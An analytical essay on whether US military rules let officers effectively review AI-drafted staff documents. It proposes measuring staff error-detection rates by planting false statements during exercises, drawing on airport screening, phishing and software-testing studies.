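The four conditions can't substitute for one another. Even with all night to check the report on the river crossing, the major would not have been allowed to open the intercept. The lieutenant with the march plan could open everything but didn't know to ask about the length of the column. If each condition held for 80% of documents, independently of the others, all four would hold for about 41%.

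Under the Army memo, an officer should verify all outputs, which takes about five hours for a summary with 100 factual statements. If the summary is due in one hour, the officer can check only 20 of them. If five of the 100 are false and the officer picks at random, the check will find one on average. The officer has to either miss the deadline or fall short of the rule, and a rule to verify everything doesn't help the officer choose which 20 to check.

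The Marine message and Directive 505 don't address time either. The public affairs instruction requires a plan for review but sets no minimum time for it. The January strategy pushes staffs to work faster by making cycle time and adoption rates "decisive variables" that the department must measure and manage. It also calls for measures of mission impact, which could include the effects of errors, but it doesn't mention errors that users miss.

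**Access.** Directive 505 does the most to give reviewers access to sources, because of its rule on traceable data. Under the Army memo, developers should make outputs explainable "as required", which can include showing where data came from. According to the Marine message, GenAI.mil can answer from documents the user uploads, so the user has access to at least those sources.

The strategy could help some reviewers, perhaps unintentionally. It lets the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office direct the release of department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and checking a summary ought to count as a valid purpose. But anyone who refuses the office's request has up to seven days to justify the refusal, while a brigade may have only eight hours to plan.

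**Knowledge.** Directive 505 requires agencies to ensure their staff have the AI skills their roles need, and the June memorandum orders the new curriculum. Public affairs staff have to keep learning about the risks of AI. The Army's 2025 memo requires annual training, but the courses it lists cover security and records. Training in how models fail is useful, but it won't teach a lieutenant the facts of military work, such as that the last vehicle arrives an hour after the first.

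The strategy also sets a goal of putting new models into use within 30 days of their public release, so reviewers will more often have to learn how a new model behaves. Newer models should make fewer errors, which may well justify the extra learning.

Directive 505 is the clearest on the reviewer's authority because it requires that staff be able to reject AI findings. The Army memo asks developers to ensure that users can "accept or reject" a model's output, and the public affairs instruction requires a plan for approval. The Marine message makes people responsible for verifying output but doesn't say what happens if they can't do so.

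A captain may be free to delete the model's text but not to delay a colonel's morning summary until noon. None of the rules requires the colonel to accept the delay.

By these four tests, Directive 505 comes closest to requiring effective review, although it does not address time. The June memorandum and the strategy barely address the reviewer's position.

Records could later show whether a review was effective. Under the Army's 2025 memo, the prompts and the draft would be kept, and the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) explains how federal records law applies to such material, including audit trails. But none of the rules requires reviewers to record which sources they opened. Even the public affairs instruction calls only for a statement in the metadata that someone reviewed and verified the product, which a person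 who only skimmed it could also enter.

Practice may also fall short of the rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The GAO also found that Pentagon AI projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). Those projects include target-recognition software, so this finding is only indirect evidence about how staffs review documents.

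### The AI-written reports to Congress

The Pentagon's reports to Congress, for example, must be reviewed, but the review procedure isn't public. The law required 500 of these reports in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures cited in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026).

On June 12, at the Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), the department's research and engineering chief, Emil Michael, described using a model to draft an annual report. Rogelberg reports that he spoke of loading the relevant papers into the model and getting a draft in five hours instead of 200. In the remarks Rogelberg quotes, Michael didn't explain whether the five hours included checking, who did it or what they checked. The department did not respond to Rogelberg's request for comment.

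If such a report contains 200 factual statements, comparing each one with its source would take ten hours, twice the five-hour total Michael gave. The staff may have checked only some of the statements, or other offices may have reviewed the report outside those five hours. But a full source check would use only about 5% of the 195 hours saved. These reports are much easier to check than a brigade's summary, because the deadline is usually months away and the staff has the papers.

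An earlier case shows how reviewers can lose the authority to reject a draft. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, recalled that a short-staffed team owed Congress a report. He told the team, "use GenAI.mil, do the best you can", because he was not going to tell Congress there would be no report. About a week later, the team told him the report was the best they had written in five years.

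They may be right, and there is no evidence that the report contained errors. But they were judging their own work, and Glassman didn't identify the report, so outsiders can't compare it with earlier ones. The team was also short of people, and it needed them for checking as much as for writing. Glassman said the department had lost "some really, really good people" through its resignation program and that staff were "pressurized" to use the tool.

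### The case for light rules

Defenders of light rules start with the need for speed. The January strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Michael Perry (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that many commanders prefer an 80 percent solution now to a perfect one that comes too late, though he adds that a flawed decision is still flawed when someone makes it instantly.

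The five-hour check supports this argument, because the enemy may reach the river while a brigade is still verifying its summary. A detailed national rule could easily cause a similar delay, especially if officers feared punishment for skipping a step.

Light rules also leave room for commanders' judgment. A travel form and an attack order need different checks, and a procedure written for last year's model may be wrong for this year's. In its memo, the Army discourages commands from banning generative AI and asks them to develop their own governance processes, weighing benefits against risks. The Department of Defense (2024) published advice from its generative AI task force, which recommended simpler policies along with plain-language guidance on what the models can and can't do.

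The last part of the case is that the military already has a system of responsibility for signed work. A commander can delegate tasks but, by long custom, remains responsible for everything the unit does or fails to do. An officer who signs a bad order may get a poor evaluation or lose a command, and serious neglect of duty can be an offense under military law. Officers have always signed for work by tired and inexperienced subordinates. Perry treats language models as "junior lieutenants", capable but flawed and in need of constant evaluation. On this view, using a language model doesn't change how blame is assigned for errors in signed work.

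This is a strong argument against a national checklist but a weaker defense of rules that specify no procedure at any level. The commander's discretion protects people only if the commander uses it to decide what the staff should check.

### Blame without the means to prevent the error

Critics can reply that the signer takes the blame for errors that other people made hard to catch when they chose the model, set the deadline, cut the staff and restricted the sources. In the one-hour example, the officer who checks 20 statements lets through four false ones on average. If one of them sends a company to the wrong bridge, an investigator can find that the officer failed in the duty to verify all outputs, even though almost any officer in that position would have failed too.

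The comparison with a lieutenant also has limits. A major can ask a lieutenant where a figure came from, and the lieutenant usually knows and would risk a career by lying. A model asked the same question may fabricate a second source to support the first. Over several months, the major also learns that one lieutenant is careless with times and another with names, whereas a model may be replaced without the major having any say. Perry himself asks who is responsible if a model's recommendation leads to strategic failure, and thinks leaders need clear accountability frameworks before they adopt such systems.

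Accountability gives people a reason to check. Some of the sanctioned lawyers had the time and the sources to check but didn't, and a credible penalty might have prompted them to. But a penalty can't give the major access to an intercept, or five hours instead of one. It may also make things worse if it leads officers to hide their use of AI, because the next reader then won't have a label to warn them.

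The rules could stay light if the sign-off were divided by what each person controls. The reviewer would sign for the statements they had checked against a source, and the commander who set the deadline would sign for leaving the rest unchecked. In the one-hour example, the officer would answer for 20 statements and the commander would accept the risk on the other 80.

Like the reviewer, a commander in a hurry might sign that page without reading it, especially if it listed 80 routine lines. The page should therefore show only the unchecked statements that could move troops or start an attack, perhaps three or four of them. The commander could then allow another ten minutes for checking, remove the statements, or knowingly accept the risk.

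## How could a headquarters measure its own detection rate?

A commander who accepts the risk on 80 unchecked statements ought to know how many errors the staff usually misses. A headquarters can measure this in an exercise, but not in ordinary work. The control team, which runs the scenario and plays the higher headquarters, puts false statements into model-written documents and keeps a list of them. It then records which false statements the staff catches, who catches them, how long that takes and how many true statements the staff wrongly flags.

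### What armed forces have tried

No armed force appears to have published the results of such a test. The closest example is Red Pen Review, a classroom exercise in a course that a Marine staff sergeant wrote at the Defense Language Institute in California. *Expert-Driven Development* (Morgan, 2026) outlines the course. Students get ten minutes to mark up three AI-generated documents. The planted errors include a Marine Corps message that does not exist, an invented form number and a check-in procedure that omits the medical, dental and finance offices. Before revealing each error, the instructor asks who caught it.

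Red Pen Review would need changes to measure a detection rate. Students know that every document contains errors, and nobody counts their false alarms. Some items in the answer key, such as the word "tireless", are matters of style. The course materials give no scores.

Staff colleges have used models in exercises without measuring error detection. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes two weeks at the Army's Command and General Staff College in which a model played the corps headquarters for 61 students acting as a division staff. The model's summaries averaged 20 pages, while summaries in earlier years had rarely exceeded three. The article warns of hallucinations and automation bias but does not report measuring either. For *Human-Machine Planning* (2025), Chapa and Cantu relied on surveys and usage data from the Marine Corps' equivalent college. They found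 that students were more likely to consult the model on subjects outside their specialty, where they are presumably worst at spotting its mistakes.

In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025), a British team noticed fabrications during a simulation but did not score anyone on catching them. The model's output put a site's main entrance on the side facing the water and included a promise of armed units that did not exist. The ten participants had no military experience. The US Air Force's DASH 3 experiment, which Breaking Defense reported, scored the plans, not the people reviewing them.

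The West Point aircraft experiment used deliberate errors, though not in documents. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets switched to an AI's wrong answer 8.3% of the time and members of the public 18.2%.

The best evidence on working analysts concerns images and comes from *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 32 US intelligence analysts on 40 images, gave them half an hour of training, and tested them on 40 more. About half of the images were AI-generated. Some analysts saw one set of 40 first and the rest saw the other set first, in case one set was harder.

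The published gain of 9 percentage points, mainly from fewer false alarms, is the difference between the two groups' gains, which mostly reflects how much harder one set of images was. Comparing scores on the same images gives a smaller effect. The published regression implies that untrained analysts got 72% of set A and 68% of set B right, while trained analysts got 78% and 73%, an average gain of about 5.5 points. By the same method, trained analysts caught about 8 points more of the fakes and wrongly rejected about 3 points fewer of the real images. The separately reported rise of 0.36 in d′ fits this reading. The design is good, but a headquarters that copies it should average the two groups' gains instead of subtracting one from the other.

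### Airports, inboxes and software

Airports have planted errors in real work for decades. Threat image projection adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener either flags the bag or lets it through, and the machine then reveals that the threat was artificial. At many airports, European rules require screeners with a low hit rate to take more training and pass a test before they return to work.

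In a study of almost 1.2 million projections seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, these scores predicted how screeners did in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Each screener had to see about 100 projections before their individual score was reasonably reliable. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* likewise recommends pooling data and using a large library of threats that represents what screeners need to find.

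It is less clear whether the projections themselves make screeners better. Canadian screeners improved strongly, but through routine practice on a separate training program, so their improvement isn't evidence that surprise tests help.

Organizations send simulated phishing emails to see whether staff click on a malicious link, but these emails have worked poorly as training. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months. About a third clicked at least once. Employees sent to a training page after clicking did not become more resistant, and may have become less so. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten rounds of emails to more than 19,500 hospital employees and found that trained staff had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than untrained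 staff.

In the hospital study, about 2% of recipients clicked on an email asking them to update a password, and about 31% clicked on one about a supposed change to the vacation policy. An organization could get almost any score it wanted by choosing easier or harder emails, and a headquarters could do the same with the fabrications it plants.

Software engineers have long used planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed the method in the early 1970s. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, and people don't always manage that. Andrews, Briand and Labiche found in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (2005) that small errors generated by a program were about as easy to detect as real ones, while errors planted by hand seemed harder to detect.

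Seeding can also improve checking. At Google, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) found that programmers who regularly saw which artificial faults their tests had missed wrote more and better tests (*Does Mutation Testing Improve Testing Practices?*). The benefit for staff work may be smaller, because a programmer can add a permanent test for each missed fault, while an officer who misses a false grid reference has to remember to check the next one.

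### A design for a brigade exercise

Suppose a brigade staff reviews 20 model-written summaries during an exercise, each with 100 factual statements. The control team plants 40 false statements among the 2,000. Most of these should be based on errors that models have made. A Modern War Institute article by planners describes several types, including inverted phase lines and travel times that were off by up to an hour.

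| Type of error | Example | Consequence | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong minor detail | Mail arrives at 1500 instead of 1600 | Low | Source check |
| Invented source | A nonexistent report supports a true claim about a road | Low | Looking up the report |
| Bad calculation | A march time that ignores the column's length | Medium | Working it out again |
| Invented control measure | Phase Line Oak, beside the real Elm and Ash | High | Searching division's order |
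| Overstatement | "Will cross" where the source has "be ready to cross" | High | Source check |
| Omission | No mention that a bridge can't carry tanks | High | Reading the whole source |

The control team should set the consequence levels in advance. A staff that catches 65% of errors overall might catch nearly all of the dangerous ones or hardly any, and the commander needs to know which.

If 1% of the model's statements are already false, planting 40 errors triples the error rate to 3%. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the test would overstate the staff's normal detection rate. Spreading the 40 errors over 80 summaries would add only half a percentage point, but that would probably require several exercises. The team can first estimate the natural error rate by checking every statement in a few drafts.

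Half of the summaries should fall in a quiet phase and half in a busy one. Price and colleagues used a quiet condition with five threats in ten minutes, one after another, and a busy condition with 14 that could overlap. They also varied the order of the conditions. If the busy phase always came on the third night, nobody could separate the effect of tempo from that of fatigue. Fatigue can set in quickly. In a study described by CASRA (2018), a Swiss research center on security work, airport screeners' hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high.

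The staff should know that the exercise includes altered documents, but not which ones or how many. Some summaries should contain no planted errors. The control team has to alter a draft before its first reader sees it, since an analyst who has read the original may notice the change from memory. The simplest way to do this is to send the documents down from the simulated division headquarters.

For comparison, officers outside the brigade should write another 20 summaries from the same kinds of reports, in the same format, and the team should plant the same types of error in them. If the staff misses as many errors in these, the problem is its reviewing in general. The team should assign versions to reviewers at random, and nobody should review two versions of the same summary.

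For each flag, the team records the reviewer, the time, the sources they opened and what they did about the statement. A catch should count only if it comes before sign-off. If a battalion discovers that the attack time is wrong two hours after the brigade issues the order, that discovery belongs in a separate column.

### From 26 catches to a detection rate

Suppose the staff catches 26 of the 40 planted errors. The detection rate is 26/40, or 65%. With so few errors, luck matters a lot, and a standard formula for the 95% interval (Wilson's) shows how much:

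[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If staff catch 26 of 40 planted errors, their measured detection rate is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 78%. They may therefore miss between a fifth and half of such errors. Narrowing the interval to 10 percentage points either side would take nearly 90 planted errors, and narrowing it to 5 points would take about 350.

The formula also assumes that catches are independent, which is unlikely when one person reviews several of the errors. If each person reviews four errors, with a moderate correlation of 0.2 between them, 40 errors provide only about as much information as 25 independent ones. The interval then widens to 45–81%.

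Suppose the reviewers also flag 97 of the roughly 1,940 true statements. Their false alarm rate is then 5%, and d′ is about 2.0. At three minutes each, checking those 97 statements wastes nearly five hours.

Comparing detection rates takes even more data. If the staff catches 15 of 20 errors in the quiet phase (75%) and 11 of 20 in the busy one (55%), the gap could easily be due to chance. The team would need about 90 planted errors in each phase to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. A single exercise can therefore give a rough overall rate, but measuring the effect of tempo or of the model's authorship will probably require several brigades to pool their results.

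Individual scores would be almost meaningless. If reviewers who would all catch 65% of errors in the long run were each tested on five errors, about one in four would catch two or fewer, and about one in nine would catch all five. A commander who praised the high scorers and retrained the low scorers would be responding to luck. The retrained officers would tend to do better next time even without the training, but the commander would credit the training.

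### How many real errors are left?

The staff will also find errors that nobody planted. Suppose it finds 13. If reviewers catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones, Mills's method gives the total:

real errors ≈ real errors found × planted errors / planted errors found = 13 × 40/26 = 20

About 7 real errors would then remain in the 20 summaries. This estimate is very uncertain because both the 26 and the 13 depend partly on chance. The counts are consistent with a total of roughly 14 to 31 real errors, which would leave between 1 and 18 unfound.

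Chance aside, the estimate will be wrong if planted errors are easier or harder to find than real ones. A control team in a hurry may plant obvious errors, such as a unit from the wrong army, which make the detection rate look too high. If reviewers catch only 40% of the model's own errors, 13 catches imply about 32 errors, and about 19 remain. A team may also plant errors that are too subtle, which make the rate look too low. If reviewers catch 80% of the real errors, there were about 16, and only about 3 remain.

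The team can test the assumption after the exercise by checking every statement in a random sample of the summaries against its source. Checking four summaries would take about 20 hours. They would probably contain only about four real errors, so this check, too, would need several exercises to be informative.

A headquarters can also estimate the total number of errors without planting any, by having two reviewers check the same summaries separately. If one finds 12 real errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10/8, or 15. This works only if the reviewers' chances of finding each error are independent. Both reviewers will miss errors that seem plausible to them, so the true total is probably higher. Because the two methods fail for different reasons, a headquarters can have more confidence in the results if they are similar.

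### Is the test worth the trouble?

Planted errors may not be realistic. Airports have this problem even after years of practice: screeners judged that about a quarter of one set of projected images had visible flaws. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that artificial-looking images could undermine the system. Text is easier to fake, because a changed digit leaves no trace. The best source of planted errors is a file of fabrications that the staff's own models produced and somebody caught. That file lacks the errors that everyone missed, so the team should add any it finds in its full source checks.

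People who know about a test are also likely to read more carefully than usual, so the result is closer to the staff's best performance than to its ordinary one. It is still useful as an upper limit. If a staff that expects planted errors catches 65% of them, it is unlikely to catch 90% in routine work. The control team can check whether reviewers were more suspicious than usual by comparing the share of true statements they flag in the exercise with the share they flag in routine work. Planting a few errors in each of several exercises over a year should also help, because people can't stay on alert that long.

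The test takes time away from other training. If it takes 15 minutes to write and register each planted error, 40 take ten hours. Judging all 136 flags takes about seven more, and a half-hour debrief for ten reviewers adds five, so the total is about 22 staff hours. The control team does most of this work. The reviewers spend their time checking drafts, which they need to practice anyway. The greater risk is that a planted error could send a battalion to the wrong valley and spoil the exercise for hundreds of soldiers. The control team should therefore correct every high-consequence error that remains after sign-off before any unit acts on it.

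Damage to trust may be the most serious objection. In December 2020 the internet company GoDaddy tested its employees with an email that promised a holiday bonus, told about 500 of them that they had failed, and then had to apologize. Officers who feel tricked may stop reporting their own mistakes. A headquarters can avoid most of this damage by announcing the program, including senior officers among the reviewers, and reporting results only for the staff as a whole. It would lose nothing by leaving out names, because five errors reveal so little about one person.

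Planted reports can also damage trust, because an officer who has seen many of them may dismiss a true and alarming report as another test. So the control team should never plant anything during real operations, and the staff should treat every report as genuine until the team says otherwise.

### Getting every planted error back out

A planted error could also end up in real files. According to Lillis and Cohen, the false report on the Chinese ship circulated across the US military. A convincing planted report could spread just as widely. NORAD's false alarm in 1979 began when a simulation appeared on the wrong screens.

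The first protection is to keep the exercise on a separate network and mark every page "EXERCISE", whether or not it contains a planted error. The scenario should use invented units and places where possible. Kamali and colleagues note that false information often continues to influence people after they accept a correction. It does less harm if it concerns an invented tank battalion rather than a real one. Planted errors should never appear in a document that controls live fire or the movement of real aircraft.

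The second is a register kept by one officer on the control team, with a deputy. They enter each item before it goes in, recording its number, the document, the original wording, the false wording, the time, and everyone who receives it. Invented reports can take their numbers from a block that the real system never issues, as long as the reviewers don't know the block.

Planted errors are hard to contain because they get copied. A false time in a summary can pass into an order, an annex and the next day's summary within hours. A model can also spread the error. At the Command and General Staff College, instructors fed the model's summaries back into the system, and by the third day it was projecting the enemy's moves five days ahead. A falsehood planted on the first day could have shaped that forecast without appearing in it word for word.

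When the exercise ends, the officer therefore searches for each item in the documents, the chat logs and any database from which the model retrieves text, and corrects or withdraws everything that drew on it. If records rules require the unit to keep copies, the officer puts them in a separate, clearly marked archive. Every reviewer receives the full list of false statements with the true versions beside them. The officer closes the register only when all 40 items are accounted for. If one is missing, the safest course is to withdraw every document from the exercise until somebody finds it.
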